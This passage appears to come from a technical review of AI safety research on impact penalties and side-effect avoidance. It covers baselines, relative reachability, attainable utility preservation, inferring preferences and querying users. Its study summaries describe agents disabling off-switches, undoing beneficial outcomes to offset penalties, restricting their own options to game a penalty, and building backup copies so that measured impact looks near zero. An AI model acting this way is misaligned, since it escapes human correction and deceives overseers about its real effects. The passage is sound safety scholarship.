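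These proofs assume an objective that always increases with each counted attribute. An agent with a bounded task score and a penalty for change has no such objective, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it, and it has no reason to use up every resource. But it will still sacrifice any amount of an unlisted variable for the slightest gain in its task score or reduction in its penalty.

In the same model, weights that are right at first can become wrong as the world changes. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being have about 0.07, so it is correct to concentrate on revenue and engagement. At the best point all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and continuing with the same objective does harm. If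 the robot wastes no resources, an objective made from the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to raise real utility, but only near the current state. People therefore have to replace the objective before the world has moved too far, and the robot must not stop them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the process converges on the best possible state if people keep updating the objective and the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant. This is the paper's best argument for limiting impact, but it assumes that a robot can avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, which they expect to remain difficult.

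### Whether weights can avoid human values

Designers cannot take the weights from physics, as Naiff and Goel show with an example from a later post by Armstrong. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with that change.

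Very small things cause the same difficulty as very large ones. Krakovna worried that in the real world an impact measure would mostly reflect heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules, none of which people care about. If a million air readings each differ from the baseline by 0.01 units, with equal weights they add 10,000 to the penalty, and a difference of 50 in the death rate hardly matters. One remedy is an agent that cannot perceive such details, but Krakovna pointed out that some things people care about are also hard to perceive, such as a poisonous gas in a room.

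In her AXRP interview, Krakovna retold an example of Armstrong's about a bucket of water at the edge of a swimming pool. A robot crossing the room may knock the bucket into the pool. If it contains ordinary water, probably nobody minds, but if the water is special, the spill matters. She was not sure how much she liked the example. Designers could distinguish the two spills by listing the water's chemical composition, but they would still need to know which differences in composition matter to the owner.

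Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the agent reduces the total mass of waste and may produce mostly toxic waste as a result. Weighting each substance by its toxicity would correct that, but toxicity means harm to living things that somebody wants to protect. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a deviation measure has to distinguish good, neutral and bad effects, and that how to specify the distinction is an open problem. A designer who writes down the value of each effect can make the same kinds of mistake that made the penalty necessary.

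In 2019 Rohin Shah, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the general version of this argument. He thought it hard for an impact measure to be at once objective (not dependent on human values), safe (preventing every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the AI do valuable work). He said that proposed measures were clearly designed to be objective and safe, but that the proposals usually included little about usefulness. He expected a strong trade-off between the three.

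Shah's argument is convincing for the weighted-variable distance, though he did not offer a proof. A cure that saves a million people and a plague that kills a million move the population equally far from its baseline. If the penalty for that change is large enough to stop the agent from causing the plague, it will also stop the agent from providing the cure, unless some other variable distinguishes them. Designers can add variables such as the number of infections or grieving relatives, but they will choose those variables because they already know which outcome is bad.

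A penalty with neutral weights contains some information about what people want, because the baseline does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons why a world without the agent tends to suit people: people have already improved it, they would go on improving it, and evolution has adapted their preferences to it, as with their need for oxygen. The paper measures catastrophe by how far an agent moves the value of the world from this baseline's value towards that of a very simple course of events that has no connection to human preferences.

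In one of its examples, a world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. Positions near one square are good for people and positions near another are bad, and a person has already brought the world close to the good square. The baseline is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for the unrelated course of events. About 4.1 of this comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from improvements the person would make later. Even a crude penalty for leaving the baseline therefore protects some of this value, and with an inaction baseline it also protects the later improvements. However, the grid was designed to have this property, and a neutral penalty still does not distinguish improvements from other departures from the baseline.

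### Whether impact is easier to learn than values

The case for a penalty whose weights must reflect human values is that "few effects" may be a simpler idea than "no bad effects", even if it isn't entirely value-free. Otherwise, designers might as well teach the AI those values and do without the penalty. Krakovna calls research on side effects "minimalistic value alignment". An agent that has learned only a general preference for low impact may not do exactly what people want, but it could still avoid turning everything into paperclips.

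Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think that impact is easier to learn. An agent that stays in the low-impact region needs an accurate measure only there. Outside it, the measure has to be only good enough to send the agent back. Overestimating an impact is also less serious than underestimating it, since it makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

The last claim is too optimistic for a weighted distance, because overestimating a variable's importance is safe only if the agent responds by doing less. In the earlier cancer cure example, doubling the weight on the death rate raises the penalty for simply publishing the cure from 60 to 80, but raises the penalty for the plan that controls people from 25 to only 26.

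Another reason is that weights can be on the wrong variable and still work. People care less about the Moon for its own sake than about other things, but many of those things would change if it disappeared. A measure that includes the Moon therefore protects them indirectly. Armstrong's use of Venus is similar. This indirect protection works only against harms that would disturb the substitute variable.

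Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, but disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, designers could be cautious and use the highest estimate that anyone gives. This seems sensible for two people, but among eight billion, the person who cares most about each variable would set its weight, and somebody probably objects strongly to almost any change. An agent with those weights might never act, so designers would have to decide whose objections count.

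### Asking which features may change

People can answer questions about a few features that an agent is about to affect, even if they can't write down a million weights. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into three groups. The agent may change free features, such as its own location, and must never change locked ones. It doesn't know whether the rest are free or locked, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This gives free features a weight of zero and every other feature an infinite weight.

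In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and others require moving a box that might contain something fragile, or opening a door. To work out which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans the best route with no features locked and notes which unknown features that route changes. It then locks various combinations of them and plans again until no new features appear. One box and one door are not on any best route, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

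It then chooses a limited set of questions with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most the robot could lose by asking them instead of some other set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot may ask about one feature. Crossing the carpet takes 2 minutes, moving the box takes 5, and a route already known to be safe takes 10. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box was free. It then takes 10 minutes instead of 5, a regret of 5. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet was free. It then takes 10 minutes instead of 2, a regret of 8, so the robot asks about the carpet.

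Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Like an exhaustive search, their algorithm always found a question set with the smallest maximum regret, but it took much less time than the search when there were more questions. A simpler method that added features greedily often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets. The new algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

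The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how its actions affect the world, that the user can say correctly whether each change is acceptable, and that permission to change one feature reveals nothing about another. It also assumes that a safe plan already exists. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 follow-up by the same researchers, drops this last assumption. Its robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

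For a household robot, this is a sensible way to avoid setting weights in advance. It would be harder to use with an AI that affects billions of variables, because nearly every plan changes some of them and most would be relevant. The answers also don't express degrees. A user who would accept a slightly dirty carpet but not a ruined one needs a more detailed set of features. Zhang and colleagues discuss this as an extension that greatly increases the amount of planning.

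### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

A robot might also learn weights without asking anyone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is standing unbroken in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

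Their algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for some time with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights, it simulates how Alice could have acted and calculates how likely those actions were to produce the present state. It assumes she chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, and the robot combines these with the reward for its task.

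If Alice did not care about the vase, she might walk into it on half of her trips across the room, so the chance of it surviving ten trips would be about 1 in 1,000. If she did care, the chance would be close to 1, so an intact vase after ten trips is strong evidence that she cares. But if the vase is in a corner that Alice has no reason to visit, it will be intact whether she cares or not, and the robot learns nothing from seeing it intact.

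Shah and colleagues tested the inferred weights in several small grid environments, one of which has an easy and a hard version. They compared the weights with a plain penalty for moving features away from their starting values, and with the task reward alone.

| Environment | Task reward alone | Distance penalty | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
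| Moving toy train | Breaks the train | Breaks the train | Avoids it |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | No reason to harvest | Does nothing | Harvests them |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward includes this | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward omits this | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

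The distance penalty failed with the moving train because the robot immediately broke the train to keep it from changing location. The inferred weights worked better because the train's exact position did not help explain anything Alice had done, so it had no weight. In the battery environment, the robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted it to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, since either preference would have left almost the same evidence.

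The failure in the last row is expected, because Alice never had a reason to go near that vase. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it also considered starting points from which she would have passed the vase, so it avoided breaking the vase. The results also depend on how long the robot thinks Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she wants other things done. For example, if it thinks she picked only two apples in 100 steps, she will seem not to care much about apples.

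Krakovna regarded this method as an impact measure that depends on human values but may be easier to obtain than a full account of them. It assumes that researchers supply the list of features and that the robot knows how the world works, including what Alice could have done. Without that knowledge, a robot might conclude from the existence of cancer that people don't mind having it. Shah and colleagues point out that the method can also miss things people depend on but did not arrange. The atmosphere contains oxygen despite human activity rather than because of it, so the method would not infer that people want oxygen. They think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable AI. It is a serious gap in an impact penalty, because the things people have never been able to destroy are the ones that most need protection from a more powerful agent.

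*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In simulated robots, the algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single state of an agent that had mastered it. This removed two of the unrealistic assumptions, but it showed only that the method could recover a skill, not that it could recover weights on a long list of possible side effects.

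### Learning weights from feedback

An agent can learn preferences from people's reactions to its behaviour rather than from what they have left behind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model of the world doesn't include the rug. The paper proposes learning about such effects from user feedback, or altering the environment so that they don't occur. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the impact penalty to decide when to ask for feedback. A high penalty would prompt the designer to give it, which would be particularly useful when a plan scores well on the task but has a large impact.

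Naiff and Goel propose using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, to limit impact. People would rate how large an action's impact was, separately from how good it was, and a second classifier would learn to predict these ratings. Naiff and Goel would do this only after the main model had learned how the world works, so that later changes in its understanding would not disturb its concept of impact. Nobody would have to list variables or weights, but the raters would have to notice the effects they are rating. Naiff and Goel also warn that the model may learn to exploit errors in the classifier.

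Feedback can also teach an agent to value the wrong things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines reward learning when people's choices reflect both what they want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. In a small mathematical example, standard reward learning mixes the two, and an agent that maximises the learned reward becomes severely misaligned. Even slight confusion between means and ends can have this effect.

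Many variables in Armstrong's list are means of this kind. People care about share prices and hospital incomes mostly for what the money makes possible, so raters would probably give both a substantial weight. The mistake should do less damage in an impact penalty than in a reward, because the agent tries to keep hospital incomes at their baseline rather than raise them without limit. But a large learned weight on those incomes would give an agent that had cured cancer a stronger reason to offset the cure.

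## 2018–2020: experiments on baselines and distance measures

Designers can get weights by asking people questions or studying their surroundings, but someone still has to list the features to be weighted. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty that works without such a list, and in a revised 2019 paper they tested it against other penalties in small simulated worlds. At every step, they subtracted β × d from the agent's task reward, where β is the penalty coefficient and d is the deviation measure. They compared combinations of baselines and deviation measures to see which choice caused which failure.

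### Measuring what is still possible

All their deviation measures depend on what the agent could still do from its current state. Unreachability measures how hard it would be to get to the baseline state, using this definition of reachability:

reach(x, y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter and reachability is the probability of ever arriving. Unreachability is then:

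d_UR = 1 − reach(current, baseline)

This measure has its maximum value of 1 as soon as the agent does anything that rules out the baseline state, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over every possible state s, where |S| is the number of states:

d_RR = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

In the paper's worked example, an agent can break either of two vases, so the world has four states. All four are reachable while both vases are intact. When γ is 1, breaking one vase leaves two reachable states and gives a penalty of 1/2, while breaking both leaves one and gives 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

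With more vases, the example shows a limit that the paper does not discuss. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.999 for ten vases, so breaking another ninety can add less than 0.001. Relative reachability therefore distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking two, but hardly distinguishes breaking ten from breaking a hundred. Total variation saturated in a similar way in the comparison of forecasts.

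Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of reward functions, each of which stands for a goal the agent might have had. V_r(s) is the most reward that an agent with goal r could collect from state s, with later rewards discounted:

d_AU = (1/n) × Σ_r |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|

Here n is the number of reward functions. If there are a hundred vases and a separate reward function for keeping each one intact, this penalty rises by the same amount for every vase the agent breaks. The choice of reward functions therefore affects the result as much as the choice of variables did in Armstrong's list.

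Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and attainable utility have the same form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d = Σ_x w_x × f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

This is still a weighted sum of differences from a baseline, but the differences are now in what the agent can reach or achieve, rather than in facts about the world such as the price of a loaf.

| Measure | What the sum covers | Weight | Changes that count |
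|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-variable distance | Listed facts about the world | Set by the designers | Rises and falls |
| Relative reachability | Every possible state | 1/number of states | Falls only |
| Attainable utility | A set of goals | 1/number of goals | Rises and falls |

The last column depends on the function f. "Truncated" versions use max(difference, 0), so they count only losses, while "absolute" versions count changes in both directions. Either version can be used with either measure. Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility with one goal for each state, provided the agent cannot return to that state later in the same episode.

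Weighting all states equally is still a choice of weights, and Krakovna and colleagues note that people value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. That would reintroduce the difficulties of learning weights, with far more states than anyone could rate one by one.

### How the tests worked

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state and updates it after every step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, or runs through the world from its starting state. It explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

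They also gave each world a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designer really wanted, including safety. They scaled it so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes.

Tuning β on the hidden score makes a success weaker evidence than a failure. A failure means that none of the eight values produced safe behaviour. A success means that at least one did, but designers could find it only because the hidden score already gave them a reliable measure of safety. In a new setting they would not have such a measure, and if they did, they could put it into the reward.

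The researchers also used a perfect simulator to find out what would happen if the agent did nothing. Outside a simulation, the agent has to estimate this baseline, so the experiments tested only which behaviour the penalties would encourage if that estimate were perfect.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent loses a point for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside.

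| World | Score without a penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility failed | All passed | All passed |
| Vase | 0.98 | All passed | Most versions failed | All passed |
| Box | 0 | Only unreachability failed | Only unreachability failed | Only unreachability failed |

In Sushi, the starting-state baseline caused interference. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so an agent with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish away and scored 0. Unreachability passed only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so this penalty was always 1 and didn't affect its choices.

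In Vase, the inaction baseline caused offsetting. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and then put the vase back to match the baseline, where the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. Putting it back loses no points, so offsetting is worthwhile for any penalty weight β above zero if the penalty counts the rescue as a deviation.

Unreachability and truncated relative reachability avoided offsetting when γ was 1, because they then penalise only irreversible losses. The agent can always put the vase back, so rescuing it added no penalty to offset. Truncated attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning. Under every absolute version, the agent offset the rescue. With the stepwise baseline, every version passed, because the agent incurs the penalty for the rescue once, when it collects the reward,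 and cannot recover it later.

In the Box environment, unreachability failed with every baseline. Even the careful route is irreversible, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, because a box in a corner rules out many more states and goals than a box pushed aside.

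Across the three worlds, the best combinations were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted, truncated relative reachability with the inaction baseline. But an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. Those two worlds tested whether a penalty causes new harm, and only Box tested whether it prevents harm the task reward would otherwise cause.

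Krakovna and colleagues described avoiding these failures as a bare minimum and did not claim a complete solution. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, was unsure whether such tests were particularly significant and found the intuitive arguments for each measure more persuasive than any experiment. The exact calculation also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a small grid.

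### The off-switch

Another test checked whether the agent would let people stop it. In this environment, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it first disables an off-switch. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under truncated relative reachability and truncated attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. Avoiding being switched off lets an agent reach more states and achieve more goals, and the truncated measures don't count such gains.

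This result conflicts with the one from Vase. With the inaction baseline, only the truncated version of relative reachability reliably avoided offsetting, and it disabled the off-switch. No version of relative reachability or attainable utility reliably passed both tests with that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results here because their method for delayed effects assumed a world without chance. They also noted that the result did not hold in another off-switch world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Absolute measures also make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

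### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and the attainable utility measure. It treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch the agent, and correct the reward. Correction comes too late if the agent has already smashed the factory's equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

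Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, compares each action a with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's full reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ is the penalty coefficient and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale means that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten changes nothing.

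In an invented example, an agent that does nothing could score 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals. After pushing a crate into a corner, it could score 10, 2 and 0. The penalty is 12 and the scale is 24, so with λ at 0.67 the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.335. If the agent instead pushes the crate aside and only lowers the first score to 9, the reduction is about 0.03.

Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random and tested the agent in five small worlds. The possible side effects were trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 for a side effect without showing the agent this penalty. The auxiliary reward functions had nothing to do with crates or people, but as few as five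 were enough to make the agent careful. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a single random auxiliary reward function in much larger worlds.

Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and the agent received a net reward of 1 − λ. It therefore never finished the task when λ was above 1, while side effects returned in the crate world when λ was small. Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could lower λ until the agent becomes effective, but this can skip the safe range, as Armstrong and Levinstein had warned. A later method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

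The version of AUP that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test. In a simplified case with one auxiliary goal, the agent earns 1 point for each step it stays on, and it has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ at 0.996, disabling it immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is the difference, 1, even though the agent would be switched off if it never disabled the switch.

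### Turner's case against a list of variables

Turner had argued for this approach in an earlier blog post. Barnett quotes its central claim: "Impact is change to our ability to achieve goals." Turner concluded that impact is not about particle positions, the identities of objects, or a list of variables. He had come to think that the trouble began with penalising "effects on the world", because an agent penalised for these has a reason to stop everyone else from causing them too.

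He used Yudkowsky's pink cars as an example. Painting some cars pink hardly affects what anybody can do next, but filling the universe with pink cars uses up the materials for every other project. The penalty counts such losses. It also counts gains, because an agent that becomes better at nearly every goal has become more powerful.

This argument is strong when the danger is a takeover. AUP would heavily penalise the plan to control everyone in the earlier cancer example, because an agent with that control could achieve far more than before, provided that it held the power itself. Attainable utility measures power more directly than Armstrong's temperature of Venus, which was meant to detect it.

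The argument is weaker for ordinary harm. Turner's formula uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability, and the two can differ. He later accepted that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculations. A list of variables can include such a vase. Turner also accepted that a penalty meant to prevent all such damage would have to be based on some knowledge of what things are and which of them people value, for instance to treat a cat differently from a pigeon. Lindner and colleagues add that AUP still requires someone to specify the goals the agent might want to pursue.

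### What the stepwise baseline misses

The stepwise baseline solved the vase problem by resetting at every step, but this means the penalty can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact at that moment, so the action seems harmless. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent skipped its latest action, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and there is no penalty.

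The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent runs one rollout from the state after its action and another from the state it would be in if it had skipped the action. The first ends with a broken vase and the second with an intact one, so the penalty covers the breakage in advance. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead replaced each value V_x with an average over the whole rollout:

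RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ V_x(state after k steps of inaction from s)

Rollouts can also make a safe action look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after taking off, so the simulation omits the landing the agent would have prepared. They suggest using the agent's own policy for the rollout instead of inaction.

The stepwise baseline can also leave damage unpenalised where doing nothing is unsafe. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A baseline of following the road would be better, but such a default is hard to define without writing a new one for each task.

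The most serious drawback is that the agent has no incentive to prevent harm that its earlier actions would otherwise cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the baseline is a world in which the door stays open and the vase breaks. Closing the door therefore brings no reward, and an absolute measure would even penalise the agent for saving the vase.

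The same problem is more serious when the agent is driving a car. If the agent accelerates and then does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for that collision when it decides to accelerate. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the inaction baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode. This baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. They distinguished the two cases by the task, since keeping the vase off the belt is the purpose of the rescue, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. They proposed rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, rather than once for the rescue, so that it would lose that reward if it put the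 vase back.

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of those states.
- Many tasks have no single state that counts as finished.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

They considered the problem unsolved in 2021. They proposed using a causal model to identify the consequences of completing the task, so that the agent would leave those alone but could still undo everything else. Designers would need a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings to do this. The proposal resembles the exemptions that Yudkowsky discussed.

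### Keeping future tasks possible

The same 2020 paper proposed another way to derive the penalty. Side effects matter, on its account, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If it breaks the vase now, it cannot put flowers in the vase later. The agent therefore receives an additional reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

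Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach it from s. F(i) is the probability of task i, which the researchers made equal for every state. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

On its own, this reward causes interference. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. The researchers corrected this by imagining a second, reference agent that starts each future task from the baseline state s′. The reward for a task arrives only when both agents have reached its goal:

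Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

In the baseline world the person has eaten the food, so the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, and that task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. If the reference agent needs three steps for another task, the real agent gets the full reward if it needs three or fewer, and a smaller reward if it needs more.

The paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere. An additional reward creates this incentive if, with no task to do, some policy earns more of that reward than the baseline policy does. In a deterministic world, the corrected reward creates no such incentive. The larger of the two step counts is never below the reference agent's count, so no policy can earn more than the reference agent's value. The baseline policy earns exactly that value. In such worlds, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative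 reachability.

Chance makes comparison with a baseline harder. If a person entering a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should not interfere in those cases, but it also should not break the vase in the other 90%. The baseline would have to match what the person was actually going to do, and the researchers did not know how to ensure this outside a simulator. Armstrong and Levinstein had compared forecasts instead of single outcomes partly to avoid such problems.

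The experiments used the earlier Sushi and Box worlds, a world with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins. The numbers measure interference in Sushi and side effects in the other worlds, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes. "Approximate" agents used a small neural network to estimate the values.

| Additional reward | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
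|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the start reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a baseline avoided every failure the researchers could test. A reward for keeping the starting state reachable was useless in the coin puzzles, because collecting a coin already made that state unreachable, and further irreversible actions then lost the agent no more reward.

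These results are better evidence than the 2019 ones in one respect, because the researchers chose β by a rule that designers could follow in a new setting, without a hidden measure of safety. They set β to the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the approximate agents. However, none of the experiments tested for offsetting, which the paper's analysis predicts for a vase on a belt if the agent earns its reward only once. The exact method also ran out of memory in a world with only three boxes and three coins, where the approximate version caused about one side effect per episode.

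### Paying to lose an option

Armstrong found a different fault in attainable utility. It can make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, while its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one.

This version uses invented distances and a discount factor of 0.9. The blue button is eight steps to the east, so reaching it is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The red button is three steps south of that path's midpoint, so it is seven steps from the robot at the start, three at the midpoint and seven at the end. The attainable utility of the red button therefore rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back to 0.48. With the stepwise baseline and a coefficient of 1, these changes add up to a penalty of 0.50. The trip's net value is −0.07, so the robot stays where it is.

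Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 12 turns. The red button is then 15 turns away, and its attainable utility falls from 0.48 to 0.21, for a single penalty of 0.27. Walking east then adds nothing to the penalty, because wherever the robot is along the path, it has to wait for the block to end before it can go south. The plan is worth 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, so the robot blocks itself and walks to the blue button. It gives up a move it was never going to make, only because the penalty depends on what it could have done.

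Armstrong showed that the starting-state and inaction baselines have the same problem. In both, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot receives a penalty whenever it moves closer. It can reduce that penalty by making sure it cannot reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

He then traced the fault to the deviation measure. Attainable utility, relative reachability and the future-task reward all depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing an action changes the penalty. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world, or on the current and previous states, is an ordinary reward, and an agent that maximises such a reward gains nothing by restricting itself. The weighted-variable distance is such a penalty as long as its list leaves out the agent's own abilities, because a variable like the price of a loaf is the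 same whether or not the robot can move south.

Armstrong qualified this conclusion, because the same event can be described in two ways. Designers could say that a robot with locked wheels has fewer actions available, or that it has all its actions but is in a state where some of them do nothing. Under the second description, attainable utility is a function of the state and the agent is formally consistent, but it would still lock its wheels.

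## 2020: when a second agent does the work

An agent can lower its penalty by locking its own wheels, which changes what it could have done. A second agent gives it other ways to lower the penalty. The oldest of these works even if the penalty doesn't measure abilities, because the fault is in the baseline.

### Backups and crowds

Suppose a health service asks two AIs to cure a cancer. They share the work, and if either stops, the other does all of it. *low impact*, which credits Armstrong with noticing the problem, explains that if one AI does nothing, the other will do almost exactly what the first was going to do. Each AI's baseline therefore already contains the cure, and each would calculate a penalty R close to 0. Together, though, they move the listed variables by 60, as publishing a cure did in the earlier example.

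An agent might also build its own backup. During one task this seems harmless, because the pair takes the same steps the agent would have taken alone. When the next task begins, the backup is part of the baseline, and each machine's measured impact is almost zero. Designers could prevent this by keeping a baseline from before the backup existed, but that does not help when people supply the second AI.

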